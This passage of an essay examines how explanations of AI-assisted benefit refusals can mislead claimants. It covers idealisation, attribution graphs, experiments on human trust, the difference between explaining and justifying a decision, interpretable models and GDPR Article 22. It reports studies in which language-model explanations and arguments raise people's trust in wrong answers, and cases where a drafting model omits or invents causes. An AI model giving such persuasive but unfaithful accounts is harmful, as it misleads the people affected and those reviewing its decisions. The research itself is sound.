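Here $P$ is the pressure of a gas, $V$ its volume, $n$ the amount of gas, $T$ its temperature and $R$ a constant. The law treats the molecules as if they never attracted or repelled one another. Real molecules do, but at low pressure and high temperature these forces hardly affect the result, and ignoring them makes the main relationship easier to see. Philosophers call such a deliberate distortion an idealisation.

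In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) argues that simplified explanations of AI can work in the same way. His main example is LIME, which uses a weighted sum to imitate a model near one input. He reconstructs the case against such methods in three steps: the explanation computes something different from the original model, it sometimes predicts a different output, and an explanation with both faults probably gives little understanding. Fleisher accepts the first two steps but rejects the third, because the ideal gas law has both faults and still helps people understand gases.

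Fleisher gives three signs that a false model is a useful idealisation. It is simple enough to grasp, it marks factors that make no difference (for example by setting their influence to zero), and it focuses on the pattern its users care about, even if that means ignoring real influences. Biologists' model of why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours has the third sign. It falsely assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, but it shows how sharing benefits the bats in the long run. Fleisher treats the signs only as evidence, since a bad model can also be simple. He also concedes that current explanation methods often disagree with one another.

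Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that "explanations must be wrong." An explanation that matched the model on every input could replace the model, so a separate explanation must differ from the model on some inputs. If it agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, it is wrong the other 10 percent, and the reader cannot tell whether it is wrong in her case.

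Rudin adds that a simplified explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model reaches them. COMPAS, a program used in US courts, predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. A rule based on race could imitate its predictions fairly well even if the program does not use race, because race is correlated with age and criminal history. In that case, anyone who took the rule for an explanation would wrongly blame the program for using race.

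Her argument is strongest against explanations that try to imitate a whole model. A letter can include a narrower claim, for example that the model would have recommended payment if the March record had been in the file. That claim can be exactly true even though it leaves out nearly everything the model did. Fleisher shows only that a false explanation can give understanding, not that a particular one does.

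### Omissions that change what the reader does

*SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) argues that a distortion is acceptable if it leaves intact the difference-makers, the factors that determine the outcome. One of its examples is a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, the institute assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. As a result, the model attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later dropped the assumption. By contrast, the falsehood in the ideal gas law does not affect the relationship the law describes.

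Sullivan discusses a test for this, called elimination, which she adapts from the philosopher Michael Strevens. Let $b$ be the model, $X$ the features of the input, and $I$ the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. The explanation passes if removing any of the supposedly irrelevant features leaves the output unchanged:

$$b(X \setminus Y) = b(X) \quad \text{for every } Y \subseteq I$$

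Suppose the office's letter gives the missing March record as the only reason for refusal, and so treats the address as irrelevant. The result of the test depends on how the model combines the two:

| When the model refuses | Elimination test | If the claimant sends the record |
|---|---|---|
| Only if the record is missing and the address is in the district | The letter fails, because a different address leads to payment | The model recommends payment |
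| If either is the case | The letter passes, because a different address still leads to refusal | The model recommends refusal again |

The letter passes the elimination test in the case where following it would waste the claimant's time. The test checks whether the stated reason was enough for the refusal, but she needs to know whether removing that reason is enough to get the payment.

It is more useful for a public body to ask whether the missing information would change what the reader does next. Knowing the number of layers in the network would not change this, but knowing the role of the address would if sending the record alone cannot succeed. If sending the record is enough, leaving out the address does not stop her from getting her benefit, but it can still mislead her by hiding possible grounds for a complaint.

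This fits Sullivan's advice to start from the purpose of an explanation. She notes that an explanation with several purposes has to meet a higher standard. A refusal letter usually has at least three purposes: to help the claimant understand the decision, contest it and do better next time. The letter's writer cannot know which of these the claimant will try to do.

### From an attribution graph to a letter

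An explanation can omit a cause even when nobody meant to hide it. Suppose an engineer in the benefits office traces the refusal with an attribution graph, a diagram of which features in the model influenced which others. The graph already omits some of the model's computation, because the method leaves it in error terms or in attention weights that it holds fixed. When she prunes the graph to make it readable, she also removes a weak path that starts at the claimant's address.

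Next she labels the remaining features. One of them responds to missing documents in files from a particular district, but the sample texts she looks at all mention missing documents, so she labels it "missing document". She then gives the labels to a language model, which drafts the sentence "We refused your claim because the income record for March is missing." This sentence omits the address and presents the missing record as the only reason, although the graph showed it as one of several contributions.

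Herrewijnen and colleagues, who suggested using language models for this last step, warn that these models can overinterpret accurate technical results, omit causes or invent new ones. They recommend restricting the model's instructions, giving it a fixed output format and checking the text afterwards. If the engineer compared the letter with her labels, she would catch an invented cause but not the missing address, because it was gone before the language model started writing.

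A calculation with invented figures shows how such losses can add up. Suppose someone measures each step separately, as a share of the whole effect on the output. The graph captures 0.7 of the effect, pruning keeps 0.8, and the labels are right for 0.9. If the losses are independent, the share that survives all three steps is

$$0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.504$$

or about half. If the smaller losses fall entirely within the largest one, 0.7 survives. If every step loses a different part, the losses add up to 0.6 and only 0.4 survives. The office would have to compare the finished explanation with the original model to know which of these it had.

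Rudin describes a similar effect in data entry, where steps that each look reliable can add up to an unreliable process. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1 percent of them, more than half of the questionnaires contain at least one error. With exactly 130 entries and independent errors, the share is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73 percent.

How much of the effect an explanation covers also matters less than which facts it includes. An explanation that covers half of the effect may include every fact the claimant needs, or it may omit the one fact that would have led her to consult a lawyer. The sentence in the letter looks the same in both cases. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of research on the inner workings of models, and the risk is greater for a reader who never sees the graph.

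### Explanations of wrong answers

These losses would do less harm if readers could recognise a bad explanation. Several experiments have tested whether people can at least tell when an explanation supports a wrong answer.

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) used 100 questions about everyday situations, half from each of two collections. They had the language model GPT-4o write arguments for and against the right answer and one wrong answer to each question. They then collected 3,000 ratings of the answers from people, on a five-point scale from "impossible" to "very likely". An argument for a wrong answer raised that answer's average rating by 0.47 points in one collection and 0.45 in the other, although the argument contained no new evidence.

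More surprisingly, arguments for the right answers lowered those answers' ratings, by 0.26 and 0.44 points. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues for something obvious, people start to doubt it. The explanations therefore brought the ratings of right and wrong answers closer together, even on common-sense questions, where nearly everyone is an expert.

In a study with harder questions, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a competitive Indian entrance exam. Most participants could follow an explanation but could not solve the problems. Each of them saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The researchers divided them into five groups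 of 25, each with a different kind of explanation:

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

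Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures support a milder conclusion. The reasoning text made people accept many more right answers and hardly affected how often they accepted wrong ones. Every group with an explanation judged more accurately than the group without one. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of four or seven percentage points could easily be due to chance. Still, people in every group accepted roughly half of the wrong answers, which is worrying.

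People who read the full reasoning text accepted more answers, right and wrong together, than people who read the shorter summary (64.5 against 58.5 percent), but they also judged slightly more accurately. The comparison does not isolate the effect of length, because the summary also leaves out information. Palod and colleagues do cite earlier research in which people overestimated how accurate language models were when they read the models' usual explanations.

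The participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes most often for the one-sided arguments, at 83 percent, compared with 56.5 percent for the reasoning texts. Yet a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written those arguments afterwards and was not involved in reaching the answers. A claimant's feeling that a letter makes sense is therefore no evidence that the letter faithfully describes how the decision was made.

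Prior knowledge gives readers some protection against misleading explanations. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) asked 205 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted answers that came with persuasive explanations. When participants said they had relied on the explanation, wrong answers scored 4.53 on average and right ones 4.59. When they had relied on what they already knew, the scores were 4.47 and 5.76. The gap in trust between right and wrong answers was also large on questions about law and social science, where wrong answers scored 3.92 and right ones 5.04. The researchers had removed the least convincing explanations beforehand, so ordinary explanations may be less likely to mislead readers.

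A caseworker who knows the benefit rules is better able to spot a wrong refusal than the claimant, who usually has only the letter. But if the refusal is correct under the rules, the caseworker will find no error in it, even if the explanation is unfaithful. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw explanations one at a time trusted unfaithful ones as much as genuine ones.

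### Civil servants and algorithmic advice

Caseworkers also differ from paid volunteers because they make such decisions for a living and may have to answer for them. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) used three experiments to look for automation bias (relying too much on an automated recommendation despite warning signs) and selective adherence (following advice when it matches a stereotype).

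In the first experiment, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. A prediction from an algorithm influenced them no more than one from a human expert, so they showed no automation bias. In the second, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. Civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern, but the experiment took place after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them unusually careful.

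Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just Like I Thought*, gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock system for predictive policing. The officers followed the recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgement, and explanations had no effect on how much they trusted them. They conclude that officers may correct faulty recommendations, but that a fair AI system is unlikely to correct an officer's bias. In the benefits office, a caseworker who already distrusted claims from a certain district might accept the model's refusals of those claims whatever the explanation.

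Members of the public seem easier to reassure. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024) reports two experiments in which an explanation "in any form" increased people's trust in recommendations from the police. The researchers suggest that people may respond to a government's effort to explain itself, regardless of what the explanation contains. If so, a misleading explanation could increase trust as much as an accurate one.

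The largest test, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), studied real admissions decisions on 19,545 applications to a selective US university. The researchers built two models that were similarly accurate but put more than 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each application, admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random. A more favourable score did not noticeably increase an applicant's chance of admission.

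This is good evidence that experts do not automatically follow a score, but the officers also had essays, recommendation letters and other material to consider, and the university did not use the score as a cutoff. A caseworker who receives a recommendation to refuse, with a ready-made reason, is under more pressure to agree than the officers were. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research in which people relied more on automated advice when tasks were complex or time was short, and showed less automation bias when they had to account for their decisions.

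Other field studies that Lee and colleagues summarise show that human discretion can correct a model's errors or add new ones. Child-welfare workers were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. But when judges in Kentucky departed from an algorithm's recommended bail terms, they imposed harsher terms more often on Black defendants than on comparable white ones.

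### When explanations help people catch errors

Palod and colleagues got their most encouraging result when they showed people arguments both for and against an answer. These people accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones than people who saw no explanation. No one-sided argument did both. The benefit was largest among participants who thought they might solve a problem given enough time. With both sides, 64.0 percent of their judgements were correct, compared with 47.4 percent without an explanation. Among those who said they could not solve it, 56.7 percent were correct with both sides and 46.7 percent without an explanation. People who said they already knew the answer did worse with both sides than with no explanation, although these subgroups were small.

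Palta and colleagues found that presenting arguments for and against an answer narrowed the gap between people's ratings of right and wrong answers. In one collection of questions, right answers scored on average 1.76 points higher than wrong ones without arguments, and only 0.97 points higher with them. In the other, the gap shrank from 1.94 to 1.46 points. Most of the change came from lower ratings for right answers. The two results are compatible, because Palta and colleagues' participants could already judge the answers well, so a clever objection was more likely to make their judgments worse. Seeing both sides may help a caseworker with a complicated file but only make one with a simple file less certain.

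*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a larger improvement. Twenty volunteers answered 12 trust-evaluation questions with and without a language model's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29 percent and their confidence by 25 percent. The result is promising, but the sample is very small, and an average improvement does not show whether the explanations helped when the model was wrong.

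Even a useful explanation helps only if someone reads it. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants played lending officers. They often chose not to see why an AI system rated one borrower riskier than another, although the explanation could have revealed that race or gender had played a part. They skipped the explanation most often when their bonuses depended on loan repayment. A benefits office that rewards caseworkers for speed could create the same incentive to skip explanations.

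### What a letter could disclose about its limits

The ideal gas law rarely misleads physicists, because they know that it fails at high pressure. Sullivan points out that people who receive explanations of AI usually have no such knowledge, so someone has to tell them where the simplification stops being accurate. The benefits office could do this by describing which changes to the file it tested and what happened:

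> We added the March record to your file and ran the system again. It still recommended refusal. It recommended payment only when we also changed your address.

With this information, the claimant would know that sending the record alone is unlikely to help and that she has a reason to complain. If the office had tested only the record, it could say so and add that it does not know whether other parts of the file affected the result. It could also tell her that the recommendation varied between runs or that a language model drafted the letter.

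A short list of what the office did and did not test would help the claimant more than a general warning or a coverage figure, because she could use it to decide what to ask for next. The warning "Automated systems can make mistakes" is true of every letter, so it gives nobody a reason to act differently. A statement that the explanation covers about half of the measured effect is more precise, but the claimant still would not know what the other half contains.

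Sullivan recommends studies that ask readers what they think an explanation is for and where its limits lie. An explanation would succeed only if readers recognised its limited scope. Research on related kinds of warning gives mixed results. In one experiment that Palod and colleagues cite, showing people a system's confidence brought their trust closer to the system's real reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate. In another, several interventions reduced reliance on bad advice without making people better at telling it from good advice. In a third, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or noticed inconsistencies.

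Those experiments tested people using AI advice, not people who had received a refusal. An office could test its own wording with volunteers and invented claims. One group would get the ordinary letter, and another would get the letter with the test results. The office would then compare how many in each group chose a step that could succeed, such as contesting the use of the address when sending the record alone would not be enough.

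## Explaining a decision and justifying it

Suppose the benefits office also has two officials, Anna and Ben, who decide claims without a computer. Each receives a claim from the same district with no income record for March, and the office's rules require refusal when a record is missing. Anna goes through the records, notices the gap and refuses the claim. Ben decides to refuse because he distrusts people from that district, then searches the file for a reason he can cite and finds the gap. They send identical letters, which correctly state that the March record is missing and that the rules require refusal.

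Both claimants get the outcome the rules require. But if the record had been in the file, Anna would have paid, while Ben would have looked for another reason to refuse. We can therefore call both refusals justified and still object to how Ben decided. He got the right answer by luck, and he may refuse the next person from that district even if their file is complete.

### Causes and reasons

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, distinguishes three ways of explaining an action. An intentional explanation gives the reasons the person acted on. A causal explanation gives the cause of the action, which may not be a reason, as when illness keeps someone from collecting a friend from the airport. A normative explanation gives the reasons in favour of the action. Anna's and Ben's letters contain the same correct normative explanation. Most readers would assume it is also an intentional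 explanation, which is wrong in Ben's case.

A language model's output also has causes, which researchers try to find with attribution scores, circuits and the other methods. But a cause is not necessarily a reason. The claimant's address can raise the probability of "refuse" without being a reason to refuse. Under the rules, the missing record is a reason to refuse, even if nothing in the network responded to it. Whether something caused a refusal therefore has to be checked separately from whether it was a good reason for one.

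Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that people with power should make the right decision for the right reasons. He wants procedures to protect people from both wrong decisions and "accidentally justified decisions" like Ben's. He gives the example of someone who bases every choice on a horoscope and happens to do very well. Lazar thinks this person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. He says the same of a community that leaves its decisions to a system nobody understands.

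### An argument in four premises

An office that relies on a model might hope to justify a refusal by explaining the model's output. Its argument would be:

1. A public decision is justified only if the considerations it rested on are lawful, relevant and correctly applied.
2. Where a model's output settles the matter, those considerations are whatever drove the output.
3. The explanation shows what drove the output.
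4. What it shows is lawful, relevant and correctly applied.

Therefore, the decision is justified.

The conclusion does not strictly follow, because premise 1 states only a minimum condition. The four premises can establish only that the decision meets this condition. A refusal can rest on proper considerations and still be unjustified, for example because the office had no authority to decide or never let the claimant respond. Premise 3 also has to cover everything important that drove the output. Otherwise the office could approve the missing record under premise 4 without noticing that the address also influenced it.

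Even a perfect explanation can establish only premise 3. If a flawless method proved that the address alone had led to the refusal, premise 3 would be true but premise 4 would be false. Research on how neural networks work internally cannot settle the other premises, because premise 1 is about what officials owe citizens, premise 2 depends on how the office organises its work, and premise 4 depends on the law and the facts of the claim.

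### Why officials owe explanations at all

Premise 1 assumes that people are entitled to more than a correct outcome. Lazar traces this to the power officials have to shape the lives of people who have no such power over them, which conflicts with freedom and equality. Citizens restore some balance by authorising officials, setting limits and rules for them, and holding them to account. According to Lazar, this works only if citizens can tell whether officials have the authority to act and are following the rules, a condition he calls the publicity requirement.

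Lazar illustrates this with a town that picks 1,000 litter constables at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. When a constable orders a passer-by to pick up some litter, neither can show that the constable has any authority. He concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority, even though it meant to. In his view, officials owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only secondarily to the person affected. They need not explain every decision, but must be able to do so if asked, in terms a reasonably competent citizen can follow.

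Vredenburgh bases her argument on the affected person's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to influence the rules, adapt to them and contest mistakes. She describes Kyle Behm, who applied unsuccessfully for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants with the same information would not have known that they had grounds to complain. Vredenburgh concludes that decision-makers owe people the relevant rules, the main reasons behind them, general information about how to meet them, and free help from experts.

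Her proposal would not expose Ben, at least not in a single case, because his letter contains the right rule and a good reason for applying it. She accepts this kind of limitation because she thinks accountability doesn't usually require knowing officials' actual motives, since unfairness shows up in patterns. For example, US regulators become suspicious when an employer hires members of a protected group at less than about 80 percent of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If Ben paid 42 percent of claims from the district and 60 percent of those from elsewhere, the ratio would be 0.7, and a similar test would require him to justify his practice, though he might refuse many people before anyone noticed.

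The account Behrends, Basl and Grant give in *What we owe to decision-subjects* fits Ben's single letter better. They argue that decision-makers have duties of consideration towards the people they decide about, and that automated systems sometimes violate these duties. Ben's claimant has this kind of complaint even though she got the correct outcome, because he never properly considered her claim.

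Some philosophers doubt that people have a general right to an explanation. *No right to an explanation* argues that they usually have none, even for a specific bureaucratic decision. Cordasco and Véliz make a narrower objection in the *Journal of Business Ethics*. They argue that an explanation helps people advocate for themselves only if it is true and they can check it. Requiring such explanations makes open-ended decisions, where decision-makers discover the criteria as they go, less accurate. They conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right, but that legality, fairness and trust sometimes can.

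Their objection barely applies to the benefit claim. Choosing a new colleague may be open-ended, but a benefits office is supposed to apply criteria that lawmakers fixed in advance, and the claimant is asking whether it did. Vredenburgh is also strictest about high-stakes decisions that distribute entitlements, as this one does. For these, she would rule out opaque procedures that leave people unable to understand how to meet the rules.

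### Whether a good track record is enough

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from patients with breast cancer, based on a plausible theory that clinical trials later showed was false. In medicine, it is therefore often better to know that a treatment works than to have a convincing explanation of why.

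Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, explains that some philosophers apply the same reasoning to AI and reject premise 1. They think doctors may trust a program's recommended chemotherapy dose if a reliable process produced it, whether or not anyone can explain it. Buijsman compares this to John Rawls's idea that a trial procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. If officials decide 90 percent of claims correctly and a model decides 95 percent correctly, the model makes 50 fewer wrong decisions per 1,000 claims, and an office would need a good reason to give up that improvement.

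One such reason is that a high average can hide a bad rule. Suppose 1,000 claims come from the district, of which 950 lack a required record and 50 are complete. A model that refuses every claim from the district is right 95 percent of the time, but it refuses all 50 people who are entitled to the benefit. Auditors could catch this error without explaining the model by measuring errors separately for different groups, provided they thought to compare complete files by district. An explanation that mentioned the address could prompt them to make that comparison.

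Another reply, from Lazar, is that medicine has three advantages that many uses of public power lack. Researchers can test treatments in trials, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to recover. A benefits office under pressure to save money may not want what the claimant wants. Lazar also thinks that even a wise and kind dictator wrongs the people he rules, so good results are not all that matters.

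The benefits office has one of these advantages, since it can check the model's results. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, treats outputs that someone can verify independently as a separate class. A refusal under fixed rules belongs to this class, because a trained official can work out the right answer from the file. But this ability to check also weakens the comparison with medicine, where doctors have to rely on trials because they can't look up in a rulebook whether a new drug will work. An office that can measure the model's accuracy by applying the rules to a sample can apply the same rules to the claimant's file. The model's track record is a good reason to adopt it as an aid, but a poor substitute for deciding her claim on its own facts.

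### When an official forms independent reasons

Premise 2 covers only cases where the model's output determines the decision. If Anna reads the file, finds the gap and decides to refuse before she sees the model's recommendation, the decision rests on her reasons, so it doesn't matter whether the model responded to the record or the address. Buijsman likewise recommends using AI in supporting roles, where people can explain the final decision without referring to the opaque system. He advises against systems that mostly replace the decision-maker and leave people to check outputs.

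This is probably the office's best way to justify its decisions with current technology, but only if officials actually review them. Buijsman describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Recruiters with a system that was 85 percent accurate did worse than those with one that was 75 percent accurate, because they spent less time on the task. More experienced recruiters did better with the weaker system but worse with the stronger one. If an office buys a better model, its officials may therefore spend less time on review.

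People can also be too independent and disregard accurate advice. In another experiment that Buijsman cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then saw the verdict of a system that was right 86 percent of the time. When they disagreed with it, they kept their own answer in 72 percent of cases. Their final answers were correct 53.9 percent of the time, compared with 55.5 percent for a group without the system.

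These experiments point to a problem for offices that use a model as an adviser. A recommendation can improve decisions only when it changes them, so an office cannot claim both that its model makes decisions more accurate and that the model never influences them. The office can reconcile the two claims if the recommendation only prompts the official to look again. If the model recommends refusal and Anna then notices a gap she had missed, the gap is her reason, although the model led her to it. If she changes her mind without finding anything, the recommendation has decided the case and premise 2 applies.

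An office can test which of these usually happens. It could take 50 complete files, attach a recommendation to refuse each one, and mix them with ordinary work before any letters go out. If caseworkers approve 40 of the 50 refusals, their signatures are not evidence that they had their own reasons. The office could also ask caseworkers to write down their own decision and reasons before they see the recommendation. This takes longer, so an office that introduced the model to save time may not want to do it. It also does not help with a caseworker like Ben, who has his own bad reasons.

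### Whether people face the same test

Premise 3 requires the office to know what really drove the output, but nobody scans Anna's or Ben's brain to find out what drove their decisions. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) suspect that people hold automated systems to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. Officials justify a decision by citing practical reasons, such as a missing record, not the processes in their brains. Zerilli and colleagues argue that automated decisions should be justified in the same way.

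Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates this as a short argument in order to reject it. The argument says that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that if so, it is a mistake to worry that AI systems should be more transparent. The second step is easy to doubt. If officials often don't know their own reasons, that may be a reason to check officials more rather than models less. Ben's letter cites a good practical reason, but it conceals prejudice.

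There are also practical reasons for a higher standard. The office can test a model by running it on the same file with 20 different addresses, and no run affects the next. Ben would soon notice that someone was testing him. Engineers can change a model much more easily than anyone can change Ben, so the office is more responsible for what the model does. If Ben is biased, he affects only the claims he handles, while a model with the same bias could affect every claim in the country. Lazar gives a similar example from the US courts, where the head of one company could influence decisions across dozens of jurisdictions by changing how its risk score works.

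Practical reasons can also be the wrong kind of explanation. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, killing 189 people, after a sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX sent a false reading of the plane's angle and an automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose down. The fault engineers had to fix was a design that relied on a single sensor. Saying that the system "believed" the nose was too high would make its action look reasonable but leave out that fault. Likewise, if the benefits model refuses complete files, the office needs to know what in the model or its data is responsible.

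Lazar rejects the view that people never really know why they decide as they do. He adds that officials can explain their decisions without analysing their private motives. They can state which procedure they followed, what evidence they used, whether they treated similar cases alike and who authorised them to decide. An office can answer the same questions about a model without a complete account of its computation. This standard is fairer than demanding full transparency of machines and none of people. But meeting it does not establish premise 3, because the evidence on file may not be the evidence that drove the output. No current method can fully explain what drove a large language model's output, so for now the office can at best establish premise 3 in part, by making particular changes to the file to see how the output changes.

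### Exposing bad reasons and certifying good ones

An explanation can more easily refute premise 4 than establish it. If tests show that the address led to the refusal, the office knows that something is wrong, whatever the other causes were. To certify the decision, it would have to find every important cause and show that each one was lawful, relevant and correctly applied.

A calculation with invented figures shows how uneven this is. Suppose 20 percent of refusals have an improper cause, and the office's tests detect such a cause 60 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the tests find one, the office can be certain that it exists. If they find nothing, the probability that there was an improper cause is

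$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.4}{0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8} \approx 0.09$$

When the search finds nothing, the probability of a problem falls from 20 to about 9 percent, which is real progress but doesn't rule one out. Better tests would lower it further. How much a clean result means depends on how well the tests detect problems, so an office that wants credit for one has to show how often its tests catch problems it has planted.

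Even a complete list of a decision's causes would not show whether they were relevant. A program used in American health care selected patients for extra help partly by predicting how much their care would cost. An explanation could show that predicted costs drove the selection. But hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated how ill Black patients were. To see the problem, people had to know what the program was supposed to measure and how costs related to it. In *Transparency As Design Publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2019) warn that simplified explanations of opaque models can mislead the public about such matters. They would prefer organisations to disclose what a system is designed to achieve, how well it does so and how they measured this.

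An office could reply that it can certify a refusal more simply by applying the rules to the file. If the record is missing and the rules require refusal, the refusal is correct. This is a good reply if the claimant wants to know whether the outcome was right, and some claimants will want nothing more. But this check would also certify Ben's refusal, and it could miss unequal treatment where the rules leave room for judgement, for example if the model accepted records up to four weeks late in one district but only two weeks late in another.

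Lazar adds that a decision should be robust. Explanations should show whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result, and whether the developers could have chosen another equally accurate model that would have treated this person differently. In the admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues, two similarly accurate models put most applicants in different tenths of the ranking. If the benefits office had two such models and only one recommended refusing the claimant, the choice of model would be part of the reason she was refused. The office would have trouble calling that choice a relevant consideration, even if every factor the chosen model used was lawful.

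### Using only models simple enough to read

Rudin, who argued that explanations of opaque models must be wrong, would avoid the problem by not using such models for important decisions. The benefits office could use a short list of rules instead. For example, it could refuse a claim if a required record is still missing 14 days after the office asked for it, and otherwise compare the claimant's income with the limit. Anyone could then follow the rules from the claimant's file to the refusal, so premise 3 would be easy to establish.

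A readable rule can still be a bad one, such as "Refuse every claim from this district." But lawyers, officials and claimants could find that rule and object to it before the office decided any claims. With a large language model, they may not discover such a rule until the model has refused claims.

Readability can also help people discover patterns that are accurate in the data but dangerous to act on. A neural network trained to predict deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This pattern was real, because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where they did better. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could go home would have put asthma patients in danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. But the network was right about death rates under the usual care,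 so people also had to understand that its predictions assumed that care.

Critics object that simple models make more mistakes, and have called the preference for them in medicine a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* disputes this. A more accurate system helps patients only if doctors use it, and the paper argues that doctors may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they cannot, which gives developers a reason to build the interpretable one.

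The evidence does not show that simple models are always less accurate. Buijsman cites four studies that looked for a clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability and found none. Rudin describes a few short rules based on age, sex and previous offences that predicted new arrests about as well as the COMPAS program. How much accuracy a simple model loses depends heavily on the kind of data. In an interview with The Edge Malaysia (2021), the researcher Evgeniou called opaque models "by far the best" for accuracy in medical imaging. According to the article, the gap tends to be small on less complex data but is sometimes significant elsewhere. This is an old press report, but the distinction is plausible because each column in a table already has a meaning, such as income or age, while a single pixel means almost nothing by itself.

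Written text is more like an image in this respect. The most readable model for text gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights. A claimant's letter might say "The March record is enclosed but the April record is missing" or "The April record is enclosed but the March record is missing." The two sentences contain the same words, so the model must give them the same score, although different records are missing. Developers can add weights for phrases, but there are so many more possible phrases than words that the list soon becomes too long for anyone to read.

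The office could get around this by dividing the work. A language model would read the file and fill in a form with entries such as "March record: missing", and a short list of rules would decide the claim from the form. The model would still be opaque, but a caseworker or the claimant could check each entry against the file, which makes the entries what Robbins calls verifiable outputs. The form would not include the address, so the rules could not use it. The address could still affect the result if it made the model more likely to overlook a record, so the office would have to test for that by changing the addresses in files and comparing the forms.

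Such a form works best for facts that someone can look up. It works less well when a rule requires judgement, such as whether a claimant had a good reason for not sending a record. If she writes that her former employer went bankrupt and nobody answers the phone, her excuse might not be on any list of permitted ones. A language model could mark it as acceptable or not, but the reasons for that judgement would again be hidden inside the network. The office could instead have the model copy out the excuse and leave the judgement to a caseworker, who would have to give their own reasons.

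## What the law requires public bodies to explain

When a benefits office refuses a claim with the help of a language model, it may have to explain how the system works, what part the system played in the procedure, or why this claimant got this result. An office could describe its system accurately without telling the claimant why it refused her claim, or give her a good reason for the refusal without mentioning the system. Which explanation she can demand depends on where she lives and, in the European Union, on how much of the decision the office left to the model.

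### When a recommendation counts as the decision

The EU's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers public bodies as well as companies. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as a decision to refuse a benefit. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a national or EU law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. A benefits office would normally have to rely on such a law.

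Article 22 guarantees that a person can have a human intervene, give her view and contest the decision when it rests on a contract or consent. When a law authorises the decision, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to that law, so a claimant may have to read national legislation to find out how she can object.

A 2023 ruling by the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), makes it harder for the office to argue that Article 22 does not apply because a caseworker signs every refusal. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen*, concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payments. SCHUFA does not grant or refuse loans itself, but the court held that producing a score is already an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that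 a poor score led the bank to refuse in almost all cases, and any human involvement made no difference. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court also read Article 22 as a ban in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

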